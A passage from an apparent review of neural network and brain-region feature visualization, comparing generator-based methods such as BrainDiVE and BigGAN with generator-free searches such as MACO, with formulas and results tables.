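| (0, 0, 0.8) | grass alone | 0 | 3.2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | curves and grass, no orange | 3 | 7 |

For unit 1, the imported feature is the grass. For unit 2, it is the orange, and a much better image exists outside the range. Any unit between these two, of the form $3a + 4(tb + (1-t)c)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, gives the same responses on the range and so the same picture. But a single image of orange without grass is enough to find $t$, since the response to $(0, 0.8, 0)$ is $3.2t$.

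So the argument justifies calling the separation "impossible" only for a researcher who has nothing but one unit's responses to the generator's images. Other researchers can separate the contributions by showing the unit different images, or by keeping the generator and changing the unit, as Nguyen and colleagues did with networks trained on altered photographs.

There is also a limit to how much two such units can differ just outside the range. Suppose that moving a distance $d$ from one image to another changes either response by at most $Ld$. Then

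$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \le 2L\,d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image in the range. Moving from $x$ to that image changes each response by at most $L\,d(x)$, and there the two responses are equal. This would be reassuring if $L$ were small. In trained classifiers it is usually large, because changes to a photograph that people can't see may change the classifier's answer completely. The bound therefore allows the units to respond very differently to an image that looks almost like one the generator can draw.

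In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) use a similar condition to define an unreliable visualization method as one that can give two units the same picture even though they behave differently on the images that matter. They prove that a search without a generator has this problem too. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's best and worst images and the exact responses to both. For any rule that uses this knowledge to predict the unit's responses to images, there is a unit with the same best and worst images for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the gap between the two responses. Guessing the midpoint for every image is never wrong by more than that. The theorem covers neural networks in general and several narrower classes of function.

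This is a worst-case result. A rule fails if it is badly wrong about one strange image, and the proof does not show that units in an ordinary classifier behave so irregularly. The same reservation applies to the two units above, which were deliberately constructed. Still, an ideal search over all images at least finds the unit's true maximum, which a search over a generator's range may miss.

### Random transformations and fixed magnitudes

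Olah and colleagues get readable images without a generator by changing the pixel search in two ways. First, they transform the image at random before each step, so that the search favours images that keep activating the unit anyway:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over all of them. In their settings, each step pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Fine noise tends to lose its effect when the pixels move slightly, while a curve or an eye keeps it.

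Second, they describe the image by waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform writes any image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves to equal energy and run gradient ascent on the rescaled numbers. The search can still reach every image, but it produces less fine noise. They couldn't tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes which local maximum it reaches. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Probing the Probes* applied it to concepts such as "pool table" and "boat" in a network's activations.

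Fel and colleagues found that it breaks down on newer networks. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 outputs of a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and averaged the strength of each wave. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), rules this out by fixing the magnitudes in advance:

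1. Take the Fourier transform of the ImageNet photographs and average the magnitude of each wave. Call the result $r$.
2. Give every wave a random phase $\varphi$.
3. Turn magnitudes and phases back into an image, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
4. Add a little noise, then cut out a random part, on average a quarter of the image, and enlarge it.
5. Compute the gradient of the unit's response and use it to change the phases only. Then return to step 3, for 256 rounds in all.

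Fel and colleagues chose to search over phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to search over. During the search, MACO adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel. Afterwards, it makes the regions with small totals transparent so that viewers don't mistake leftover noise for content.

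### How MACO performed

Fel and colleagues made 500 images for output units of three networks and compared them with images from Olah and colleagues' method. Their measures included the distance from photographs of the intended class in the network's intermediate layers and the Fréchet inception distance. On both, a lower score means the images are closer to photographs.

| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
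|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class photographs | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Olah and colleagues | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| Fréchet inception distance | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Olah and colleagues | 250 | 258 | 318 |

They also gave the images to six other classifiers. These recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of the other images.

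These scores are little help in deciding between MACO and a generator. The first two are better for images that resemble photographs, and the third is better for images with recognizable classes, which a good generator can also produce. Fel and colleagues left generators out of the comparison because, they say, a learned prior would inevitably get a better Fréchet score. They also acknowledge that a realistic image need not explain a network well.

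Their experiment with people, described in an appendix to *Unlocking Feature Visualization*, is more relevant. They recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance. In each of 57 trials, a participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different place in each, and judged which copy would activate the network's output unit more strongly. One group saw no visualizations, one saw visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method, and two saw MACO's, one group with transparency and the other without. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with MACO's transparent images as with no visualizations, and 2.5 times as high with its plain ones. The images from Olah and colleagues' method didn't help significantly.

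This is an advantage over the older method. But the units stood for classes such as hot dogs and broccoli, so participants probably needed little more than to recognize the class. Generator images might have worked equally well, but the experiment didn't include any. The experiment also couldn't show whether the smaller details of an image came from the unit.

Görgün and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran MACO themselves. Each network classified the images made for its own outputs. ResNet50 recognized the intended class in 29% of MACO's images and DenseNet121 in 9%, while both exceeded 99% with VITAL, the team's own method. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so their MACO results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that MACO is sensitive to its settings.

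Fel and colleagues' own tests show that visualization settings affect the results. On FlexiViT, MACO without transparency reached an activation of 5.05. This rose to 8.18 when they also removed the random crops, and to 11.7 when they removed the noise as well. Across these changes, the Fréchet distance rose from 208 to 325. The network was the same throughout, so its units alone can't account for the differences. This counts against the paper's claim that images made with penalties or random transformations are faithful because "they only depend on the model under study".

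### Driving the human visual cortex without a generator

Images made without a generator can also activate chosen regions of the human visual cortex. Matthew Shinkle and Mark Lescroart searched for such images in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They ran two hours of film clips through Inception V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and collected about 78,000 features per frame from 21 of its layers. For each voxel, a small block of tissue that the scanner measures, they fitted a weighted sum of these features to the responses of people who had watched the clips. They then maximized the predicted response over 2,500 steps, building each image from waves and applying random transformations, much as Olah and colleagues had done.

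The researchers made images for five brain regions and showed them to people in a scanner. They report results separately for two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and only in the fusiform face area for the other. The images for this area contained recognizable parts of faces. Images based on the average of four people also produced significant differences in three regions in a separate group of four.

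So researchers don't need a generator to find images that activate a region selectively, or to get parts of faces from a face area. But Shinkle and Lescroart compared their images only with images for other regions, not with photographs of faces or a generator's images. They also subtracted the average weights of the five regions before searching, so the images show what sets a region apart from the other four, which may not be what activates it most.

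The problem of the two units also applies to voxels. If two voxels responded identically to the film clips, the fitting procedure would give them the same weights and the search would return the same image for both, even if they respond differently to things the clips don't show. The images can also reflect only features that Inception V3 computes. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, avoided this second limit by training networks from scratch to predict brain responses to photographs. When they left out all photographs of a region's preferred category, the networks mostly remained selective for it. A gap in the training photographs therefore doesn't always leave the same gap in the model, at least for models of brain responses.

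### What remains of the objection

Researchers who use generators can reply that a pixel search also has a bias, toward images unlike anything the network learned from. Geirhos and colleagues measured this for the last layer of the Inception-V1 classifier, using images made by Olah and colleagues' method. At each layer of the network, they compared the activations caused by the image for a class with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, for example, the activations caused by the image for the cat unit were about as different from those caused by a photograph of a cat as the activations caused by a photograph of a pizza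 were.

This matters to anyone who wants to know how a unit handles photographs, and it makes a generator's bias toward photographs look more like an advantage. But Geirhos and colleagues didn't test a generator. A generator's images would probably score higher, but that might be because the generator had added the usual surroundings of a cat.

The methods without a generator also use statistics from photographs. Olah and colleagues measure how colours correlate in the training photographs and build this into the search. MACO takes its magnitudes from ImageNet, so it has a limited range too. Apart from the crops and noise, it can produce only images whose magnitudes equal $r$. As with a generator, the image that activates the unit most may lie outside that range.

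There are many images MACO can't produce. Plain stripes of one width consist of only a few waves, so MACO can't draw them on an otherwise empty background. It can concentrate the stripes in one part of the picture, but all the other waves must still appear somewhere. It can't exactly reproduce an ordinary photograph either, since hardly any photograph has average magnitudes. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image, particularly one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

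VITAL uses no generator, but it stays even closer to photographs. It adjusts an image until the activations inside the network match the distribution of those caused by a set of reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues point out that this can add irrelevant grass to the image, because the reference photographs for a unit that responds to an animal's face show animals outdoors. They try to remove the grass by weighting each feature by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response.

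Even the choice of coordinates affects the result. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes a search that builds each image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. The finest component alone could represent any image of that size, so the method excludes almost no images. Yet the example analysed in the paper has the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs.

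All these methods restrict or steer the search, so the fact that generators do too isn't a decisive objection to them. But the methods take different things from photographs. MACO takes one average strength for each wave, and these averages contain no information about birds or branches, or about the two appearing together. Any object in its picture has to come from the phases, which start out random and change only in response to the unit. If a branch appears, it probably raised the unit's response. A branch in a generator's picture may be there for the same reason, or because the generator draws branches with birds.

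Researchers can also find out more easily what MACO excludes. To check whether it can draw a given picture, a researcher computes the picture's magnitudes and compares them with $r$. DeePSim and BigGAN have no such formula, so the researcher has to search for a code that reproduces the picture, and a failed search does not prove that no such code exists.

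## The case for keeping the search to natural images, with broader generators

A third group of researchers accepts that a generator restricts the search but considers the restriction useful. They think the responses that matter are those a unit gives to the kind of image it normally processes. A very strong response to something no camera would record may be an artefact, so a search that excludes such images loses little. They do think a generator that can only draw ImageNet's objects is too narrow, and they propose training one on more varied pictures.

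The best-known example of this remedy is BrainDiVE, a method from *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023). Earlier studies of the human brain had used BigGAN, which limits the search to ImageNet-like pictures, mostly of single objects. BrainDiVE uses a diffusion model trained on a collection more than a thousand times as large as ImageNet.

### Why a strong response may be an artefact

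The argument works best for brains, because researchers there often search with a model of the unit instead of the unit itself. Write $\hat f(x)$ for the response that the model predicts, $f(x)$ for the real one and $e(x)$ for the model's error:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x).$$

The search maximizes the predicted response, which is the neuron's true response plus the model's error, so it favours images that the neuron responds to strongly and images for which the model predicts too high a response. Researchers usually fit these models to responses to photographs, so the errors are probably smallest for similar images, but a pixel search can move far away from them. Suppose a photograph-like image has a true response of 8 and an error of 0.5, while a strange pattern has a true response of 3 and an error of 9. The search returns the strange pattern because its predicted response is 12, compared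 with 8.5 for the photograph-like image, even though the neuron responds to the pattern less than half as strongly.

In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) argue that a pixel search on a complex model of V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, can overfit to the model's quirks and so produce images that are less effective in the real brain.

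A unit in an artificial network has no such error, because its response can be computed exactly. The noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper does activate the bell pepper unit. It is an artefact only in the sense that it is weak evidence of how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues support this with their finding that most of a classifier's layers process images from a pixel search differently from photographs. But a researcher who wants to know what could fool the classifier needs the unnatural images too.

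Khosla and Wehbe made the opposite choice for the human visual cortex. They searched over pixels without constraints and accepted that the results might be hard to recognize, because an image made with naturalistic constraints "may not be truly faithful to the model". They wanted to show what the model had learned, while Pierzchlewicz and colleagues wanted images that activate the real neuron. These aims conflict if the model is wrong about how the neuron responds to strange images.

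### Steering a diffusion model with a predicted response

Luo and colleagues built their models of the brain from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at everyday photographs. Four people each saw 10,000 photographs three times. They fit each person's model on about 9,000 of the photographs and tested it on the rest. The model passes an image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, and predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of CLIP's output.

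The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image that a decoder $D$ turns into pixels. BrainDiVE gives it an empty prompt and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. Subtract it to get a guess at the finished image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. Here $\alpha_t$ is close to 0 when the image is nearly all noise and close to 1 at the end.
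3. Mix the guess with the current image, $x'_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + (1-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t})\,x_t$. Early on, the mixture is almost entirely the guess.
4. Decode the mixture into pixels and predict the response $M_i$ of every voxel $i$ in the target region $S$.
5. Adjust the noise estimate so that removing the noise also raises the average predicted response:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} M_i\big(D(x'_t)\big)\Big).$$

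6. Remove a little of this noise and return to step 2, for 50 steps in all.

The guess in step 2 is needed because the brain model was fitted to clean photographs and would predict poorly from a noisy image. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the predicted response steers the process.

A search over BigGAN's codes can't leave BigGAN's range, but guided diffusion treats the training images less strictly. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the unguided model assigns to an image. The noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of $-\log p$, so subtracting the gradient of $\gamma \hat f$ amounts to aiming for images drawn from

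$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\gamma \hat f(x)}.$$

The actual procedure only approximates this, but the formula gives the increase in predicted response needed to offset a loss of realism. An image a thousand times less probable than another under $p$ is equally likely to appear if its predicted response is higher by $\ln(1000)/\gamma$, or about $6.9/\gamma$.

The formula also shows what a broader collection can't fix. Take the toy unit that responds to curves $a$ and orange $b$ but not to grass $c$. Because $\hat f$ doesn't depend on $c$, the exponential factor cancels when $a$ and $b$ are held fixed, which leaves

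$$q(c \mid a, b) = p(c \mid a, b).$$

Grass therefore appears as often as it accompanies such curves and such orange in the model's unguided pictures, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If orange things always come with grass in a narrow collection and a third of the time in a broad one, switching to the broad one removes the grass from two thirds of the images. That is an improvement, and a researcher who generates many images for the same unit can see that only some of them contain grass. But the frequency still depends on the training pictures, not on the unit, and a feature that accompanies orange in every picture on the web will accompany it in every generated image too.

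A broader training set isn't always more natural, because collections gathered from the web contain drawings, advertisements and logos as well as photographs. A generator trained on them can produce more of the images that might strongly activate a unit, partly because it is less tied to natural images.

### What the BrainDiVE images showed

Luo and colleagues tried the method on groups of voxels already known to prefer faces, places, bodies, words or food. They generated 1,000 images for each group and kept those with the highest predicted response. For comparison, they took the photographs that produced the highest measured response. A CLIP-type network then sorted every image into one of the five categories. For two people, the table gives the percentage of the top 100 images that it assigned to the expected category.

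| Voxels that prefer | Photographs, person 1 | BrainDiVE, person 1 | Photographs, person 2 | BrainDiVE, person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40 | 61 | 45 | 68 |
| Places | 68 | 97 | 79 | 100 |
| Bodies | 49 | 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Words | 30 | 60 | 49 | 62 |
| Food | 78 | 92 | 85 | 95 |

The generated images match the expected category more often in every row. Some of the gap probably arises because the photographs were ranked by measured response, and noise in those measurements puts some photographs in the top 100 by luck. The generated images were ranked by predicted response, which doesn't contain this noise. Ranking the photographs by predicted response as well would have made the comparison fairer.

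The diffusion model, the CLIP network inside the brain model and the network that judged the images are also not independent, because all three were trained on versions of LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. If those pictures have a bias, all three may share it, and the judging network wouldn't reveal it. Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, used a different brain model in the BrainDiVE procedure and again got images that fit each region's known preference. So the result doesn't depend on one particular brain model, although this test also relied on predicted responses.

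The more ambitious use of BrainDiVE is to find differences that photographs show only faintly. Luo and colleagues asked people to compare images for two face-selective regions, the occipital face area (OFA) and the fusiform face area (FFA). With the top photographs for one participant, 24% of answers said that the OFA images had more abstract shapes or lines, and 21% said the FFA images did. With BrainDiVE's images, the figures were 80% and 6%. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method highlights subtle differences between regions. It may, but the method could also amplify a small error in the brain model, and this participant's photographs hardly confirm the difference.

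Luo and colleagues said that someone would have to measure real responses to the images, and members of the team have since done so. Henderson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex*, report that BrainDiVE images produced robust and specific responses in the regions they targeted and could activate the OFA and the FFA differently. A later preprint, *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex*, also reports robust responses in the targeted regions, in twelve new participants.

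These measurements are the best evidence for the approach. They make it unlikely that the predicted preferences are just errors of the brain model, and the images worked on people whose scans weren't used to make them. However, Shinkle and Lescroart also activated chosen regions selectively with images made without a generator, so this kind of success doesn't show that the search has to stay near natural images. A strong response to a whole picture also doesn't show which parts of the picture caused it.

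### Macaque neurons with and without a diffusion model

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared a guided diffusion model with a pixel search. They used two kinds of model to predict the recorded responses of 1,244 neurons in macaque V4. One took its features from a network trained to classify photographs, and the other learned its features from the neurons' responses alone. For 90 neurons that both models predicted reasonably well, they made one set of images by pixel search, with blurred gradients, and another with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. All images had the same overall contrast energy, and they kept the best of three attempts for each method.

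To avoid rewarding the quirks of a single model, they trained separate groups of five models. One group guided the search, and another group, of the same or the other kind, predicted the response to the finished image. The average predicted responses were:

| Model that guided the search | Model that judged the image | Pixel search | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based | Same kind | 11.43 | 11.76 |
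| Classifier-based | Other kind | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Neuron-trained | Same kind | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Neuron-trained | Other kind | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The diffusion images score higher throughout, and every difference except the one in the first row is statistically significant. This fits the claim that unconstrained images exploit quirks of the model, but the pixel search may also have scored lower because it got stuck. If quirks were the main reason, the pixel images should lose a larger share of their score when the judge is a different kind of model. They do for the classifier-based model (52%, against 44% for the diffusion images), but they lose a smaller share for the neuron-trained model (42% against 48%).

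The judges are also models of the same neurons, so their predictions may agree better on natural-looking images because those images resemble the ones the models were fitted to. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expect real neurons to respond to the diffusion images at least as well as to the others, but the scores in the table are all model predictions.

The diffusion images differed from earlier pixel-search images for these neurons more in their scores than in what they showed, and they usually preserved the preferred feature. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a similar agreement in V4, where optimized images and the most activating natural ones both contain curved contours, textured surfaces and distinct colour combinations. The choice of method may not matter much to someone who only wants to know the general kind of feature a V4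 neuron prefers.

For the neuron-trained model, the diffusion images looked more complex and natural than the pixel images, and more like the images for the classifier-based model. The diffusion model may have recovered structure that the pixel search missed, or it may have pulled the images for both models toward the same ImageNet photographs. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues acknowledge that added priors can hide a model's biases.

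They can also set how natural the images look by changing the weight of the predicted response, which corresponds to $\gamma$ above. A higher weight raised the predicted responses. At the most natural setting, their images did about as well as a selection of highly activating natural images. This somewhat weakens the case for keeping the search natural. If a strictly natural search only equals the best photographs, a researcher could use the photographs, which contain nothing added by a generator. A generator would then be useful mainly for producing variations that are missing from the photograph collection.

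### Realism as a score

Researchers who aim for natural images may be inclined to count realism as a merit of their method, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do for Vis-Lens in *Structured Visual Landscape*. They compare Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, a diffusion-based method from 2025. Both methods start from a photograph and its CLIP output. In Zhao and colleagues' implementation, BrainACTIV shifts this output along the one direction that most raises a region's predicted response, and a diffusion model turns the result into a picture. Vis-Lens first trains a small network to turn CLIP's outputs into codes arranged around two centres, one for images that raise the response and one for images that lower it. The stronger the response to a training image, the closer its code must lie to its centre. To make a preferred image, Vis-Lens moves a photograph's code toward the first centre.

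The table gives the predicted gain in response and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A lower FID means the images are closer to real photographs. EBA is a body-selective area and OPA is a place-selective one. The last three regions are less well studied.

| Region | Gain, Vis-Lens | Gain, BrainACTIV | FID, Vis-Lens | FID, BrainACTIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 1.05 | 1.16 | 174 | 216 |
| FFA | 0.89 | 0.98 | 154 | 256 |
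| EBA | 0.96 | 1.16 | 137 | 189 |
| OPA | 0.70 | 0.70 | 166 | 225 |
| IP0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 173 | 213 |
| TE2p | 0.24 | 0.21 | 173 | 226 |
| IP1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 178 | 200 |

Vis-Lens has the better FID everywhere, but in the two face areas and the body area its images are predicted to activate the region less. Someone who chose a method by realism would choose the less effective one for exactly the regions whose preferences are best known. (Vis-Lens does have a clear advantage at lowering responses, where BrainACTIV often raised them by mistake.)

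FID is a poor guide here because it compares the generated images with ordinary photographs, and a region's preferred images shouldn't look like a random sample of photographs. The score measures how far apart two sets of images are in the average and the spread of their features. With a single feature, it reduces to

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $r$ the real images and $g$ the generated ones. Let the feature be the amount of face in a picture, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary photographs. If a face area's preferred images all have a value of 2, their FID is $4 + 1 = 5$. A random handful of photographs, chosen without any regard to the brain, gets close to 0.

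Zhao and colleagues also pool the 1,000 images meant to raise a region's response with 1,000 meant to lower it before computing the score. In the example, a pool with half its images at 2 and half at $-2$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so its FID is only 1, even though neither half looks ordinary. The published scores therefore don't measure how realistic the preferred images are on their own.

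Realism could still matter indirectly, since a brain model's predictions are probably more reliable for realistic pictures. Zhao and colleagues judged both methods by the predictions of a brain model that doesn't use CLIP. They also checked Vis-Lens with a model fitted to a different person's scans, and the results were broadly similar. But they tested none of the images on people, and they warn that biases of the diffusion model and CLIP may carry over into the images.

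### Prompts and captions

A diffusion model trained on a huge image collection helps only if the search can reach what the model can draw. *DEXTER* searches for a Stable Diffusion prompt and is restricted to words. It starts from a sentence with gaps, which are filled by BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. The search adjusts a list of numbers placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT chooses. Those words must also be in the vocabulary of the diffusion model's text encoder.

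Because the prompt is readable, the researcher gets a description of what the unit responds to most strongly, along with the picture. But some things a unit responds to, such as a particular spacing of diagonal lines, may be impossible to prompt with a short phrase, even if Stable Diffusion could draw them.

A study with 100 participants gives some support to this concern. Participants compared pictures from two methods, DEXTER and DiffExplainer, with heatmaps of the image regions behind a classifier's features. DiffExplainer is similar to DEXTER, but its prompts are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to words. Participants preferred DEXTER for conceptual similarity, such as meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. Both methods generate pictures with a diffusion model, so DEXTER's restriction to words is a plausible reason for the difference,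 though the methods differ in other ways too.

BrainDiVE uses no prompt, but captions still influence it through CLIP. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so it may give nearly the same output for two pictures that differ only in something captions rarely mention, such as the exact curvature of an edge. The brain model, a weighted sum of that output, would then predict nearly the same response to both. If a region's response did depend on the curvature, BrainDiVE could hardly discover it, no matter how many pictures the diffusion model was trained on.

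Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, trained their own diffusion model on images without captions, so as not to impose the structure of language on the visual cortex. The model rebuilds a photograph from a map of 1,000 learned visual patterns, called prototypes, and researchers can change the map before the model draws the picture. When they switched off the prototypes linked to face areas, the faces disappeared and most of the scene stayed the same. When they strengthened these prototypes in pictures without faces, objects acquired something like eyes and mouths.

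Such edits could help with imported features, because they vary one thing while the surroundings stay nearly fixed. If removing the grass leaves the response unchanged, the unit probably doesn't respond to grass. Chen and colleagues tested the edits on 1,000 images. Strengthening the face prototypes changed the predicted response of face areas by 0.81 on a relative scale, against 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes, and the figures for body areas were 0.61 and 0.16. But they had picked the prototypes because their brain model gave them large weights, and they computed the responses with the same pipeline. The test shows that the edits can still be detected after being turned into a picture and read back, but not whether a real brain would respond in the same way.

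Their diffusion model also learned from ImageNet, the collection that Luo and colleagues had found too narrow. Large web collections usually come with captions, but a researcher could discard these and train a generator on the pictures alone, so it could learn from a broader range of images without learning from text. Language would still affect which pictures are in the collection, as it does in ImageNet, whose photographs were gathered under the names of objects. Chen and colleagues add that their method may work less well for synthetic or unusual pictures, because the vision networks it builds on learned largely from natural ones.

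## Whether generators trained on ImageNet or faces can draw anything else

Training a generator on more varied pictures is worthwhile only if narrow training limits what it can draw. Researchers can test this without involving a unit by choosing a picture and searching for a code that makes the generator reproduce it. The results differ too much between generators for the training photographs to be the whole explanation. A generator trained only on faces can produce a recognizable car, while BigGAN struggles to rebuild ordinary photographs even though it was trained on more than a million of them.

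### How the reconstruction test works

A reconstruction test needs a target picture $x$ and a measure $\ell$ of how much two pictures differ. It then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting code, either at random or by averaging many codes.
2. Generate the image $G(z)$ and compute its difference from the target, $\ell(G(z), x)$.
3. Move the code a little in the direction that lowers this difference.
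4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the difference stops falling.

Call the final code $\hat z$. The difference that remains has two parts:

$$\ell(G(\hat z), x) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{z}\, \ell(G(z), x)}_{\text{limit of the range}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ell(G(\hat z), x) - \min_{z}\, \ell(G(z), x)}_{\text{failure of the search}}.$$

Researchers can measure only the sum. If it is small, both parts are small, so the generator can draw something close to the target. A large sum may mean that the generator cannot draw the target or that the search missed the right code.

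Using a target that the generator made itself shows how much of the error comes from the search, because the generator can certainly draw that target. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, reconstructed a picture with StyleGAN, used the result as the next target, and repeated this seven times. Every target after the first was StyleGAN's own output, but the pictures still gradually lost detail. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, report a more serious problem with Progressive GAN, a 15-layer predecessor of StyleGAN, where searches over the generator's codes quickly got stuck in local minima.

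The choice of $\ell$ matters too. Abdal and colleagues compared features as well as pixels, as in DeePSim's training, and took the features from VGG, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They shrank the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels for this comparison, which loses small details, so a reconstruction can score well and still lack a fine pattern that a unit responds to. A researcher can check for this by comparing the unit's responses to the original and the reconstruction.

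### Images a generator can draw but a search doesn't find

Xiao and Kreiman's searches often missed better images that the generator could draw. Reconstructing a picture is easier, because the search can compare each attempt with the target and correct individual parts. A search on a neuron has no target and gets only one noisy number per image. A successful reconstruction therefore shows that the generator can draw the picture, but not that a search on the neuron would have found it.

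Wang and Ponce measured how often searches on macaque neurons stopped short of a peak. After each search over BigGAN's codes, they averaged the final codes, changed the average in steps along each of 10 to 20 directions, and recorded the neuron's response to each resulting image. If the search had reached a peak, the response should fall on both sides of the average. They grouped the 55 experiments by whether the search had strongly raised the firing rate. The percentages below cover only the directions that significantly affected the response.

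| | Strong searches | Weak searches |
|---|---|---|
| Response peaks and then falls | 52% | 25% |
| Response keeps rising toward one end | 12% | 36% |

Where the response kept rising, BigGAN could draw a better image than the one the search had returned, and from a nearby code. Some of the difference between the columns may come from noise, since neurons that are hard to search are probably also hard to measure, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a steady rise. An unconvincing BigGAN image therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator can't draw a better one for that neuron.

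### Cats and cars from a face generator

Abdal and colleagues tested a StyleGAN trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of aligned face photographs, with 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, paintings and cars. They ran 5,000 search steps per picture, starting from either the code of the average face or random numbers. The table gives the average remaining error in the paper's own units. For searches that started from the average face, the last column shows how far the final code was from the starting code.

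| Target | Error, average-face start | Error, random start | Distance from average face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.31 | 0.35 | 31 |
| Cats | 0.75 | 0.74 | 71 |
| Dogs | 0.92 | 0.85 | 75 |
| Cars | 1.39 | 1.27 | 83 |
| Paintings | 3.53 | 3.45 | 104 |

With the better starting point for each category, the error for cats was 2.4 times the error for faces, while the error for cars was about 4 times and for paintings about 11 times. Abdal and colleagues still considered the cats, dogs, cars and paintings reasonable and only slightly worse than the faces. It is a little surprising that paintings had a larger error than cars, because the researchers chose the paintings for having the same overall structure as a face and the cars for having nothing in common with one. Brushwork may be harder to reproduce than a car's smooth bodywork, but 25 pictures are too few to tell.

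This seems to show that training on faces hardly restricts StyleGAN at all. But Abdal and colleagues had enlarged the code space to get these results. StyleGAN normally turns a code into one list of 512 numbers and sends that list to all 18 of its layers. Searching over this list didn't give reasonable reconstructions, so they gave each layer a separate list, which made 9,216 numbers in all. Write $\mathcal{W}$ for the normal lists and $\mathcal{W}^+$ for the sets of 18 separate ones. A normal list is the special case in which all 18 are equal, so

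$$G(\mathcal{W}) \subset G(\mathcal{W}^+).$$

If StyleGAN can't draw a picture with separate lists, it can't draw it with a single list either. But it may be able to draw some pictures only with separate lists, so the cars don't show that a normal code can produce a car. A search for a unit's preferred image that uses normal codes may still find only faces.

The extra numbers alone don't explain the result. When Abdal and colleagues repeated the test on a network with random weights, the reconstructions were poor even with separate lists. StyleGAN must have learned something from faces that also helps it draw cars, perhaps edges and smooth shading.

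### Traces of the training faces

The influence of the training faces showed again when Abdal and colleagues blended two reconstructions by moving in a straight line from one code to the other. Blends of two faces looked convincing, but blends of non-face pictures failed. When the two pictures came from different categories, the blends contained contours of human faces. They conjecture that StyleGAN's early layers still produce a face-like structure and that its later layers paint over it.

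A search for a unit's preferred image moves through in-between codes like these. If it stops at one, the image may contain a face contour unrelated to the unit. This is more likely when the search has little information to guide it. When Abdal and colleagues compared only pixels, without VGG features, reconstructions of cars and paintings drifted toward the average face. A unit's response usually contains much less information about the desired picture than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does.

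Training on aligned faces also restricts where things can appear. Shifting a face 140 pixels to the right in a 1,024-pixel-wide picture gave an error of 0.78, slightly more than the average for cats. Turning a face upside down gave 0.60. A face generator might therefore do badly even for a unit that responds to faces, if those faces are off-centre.

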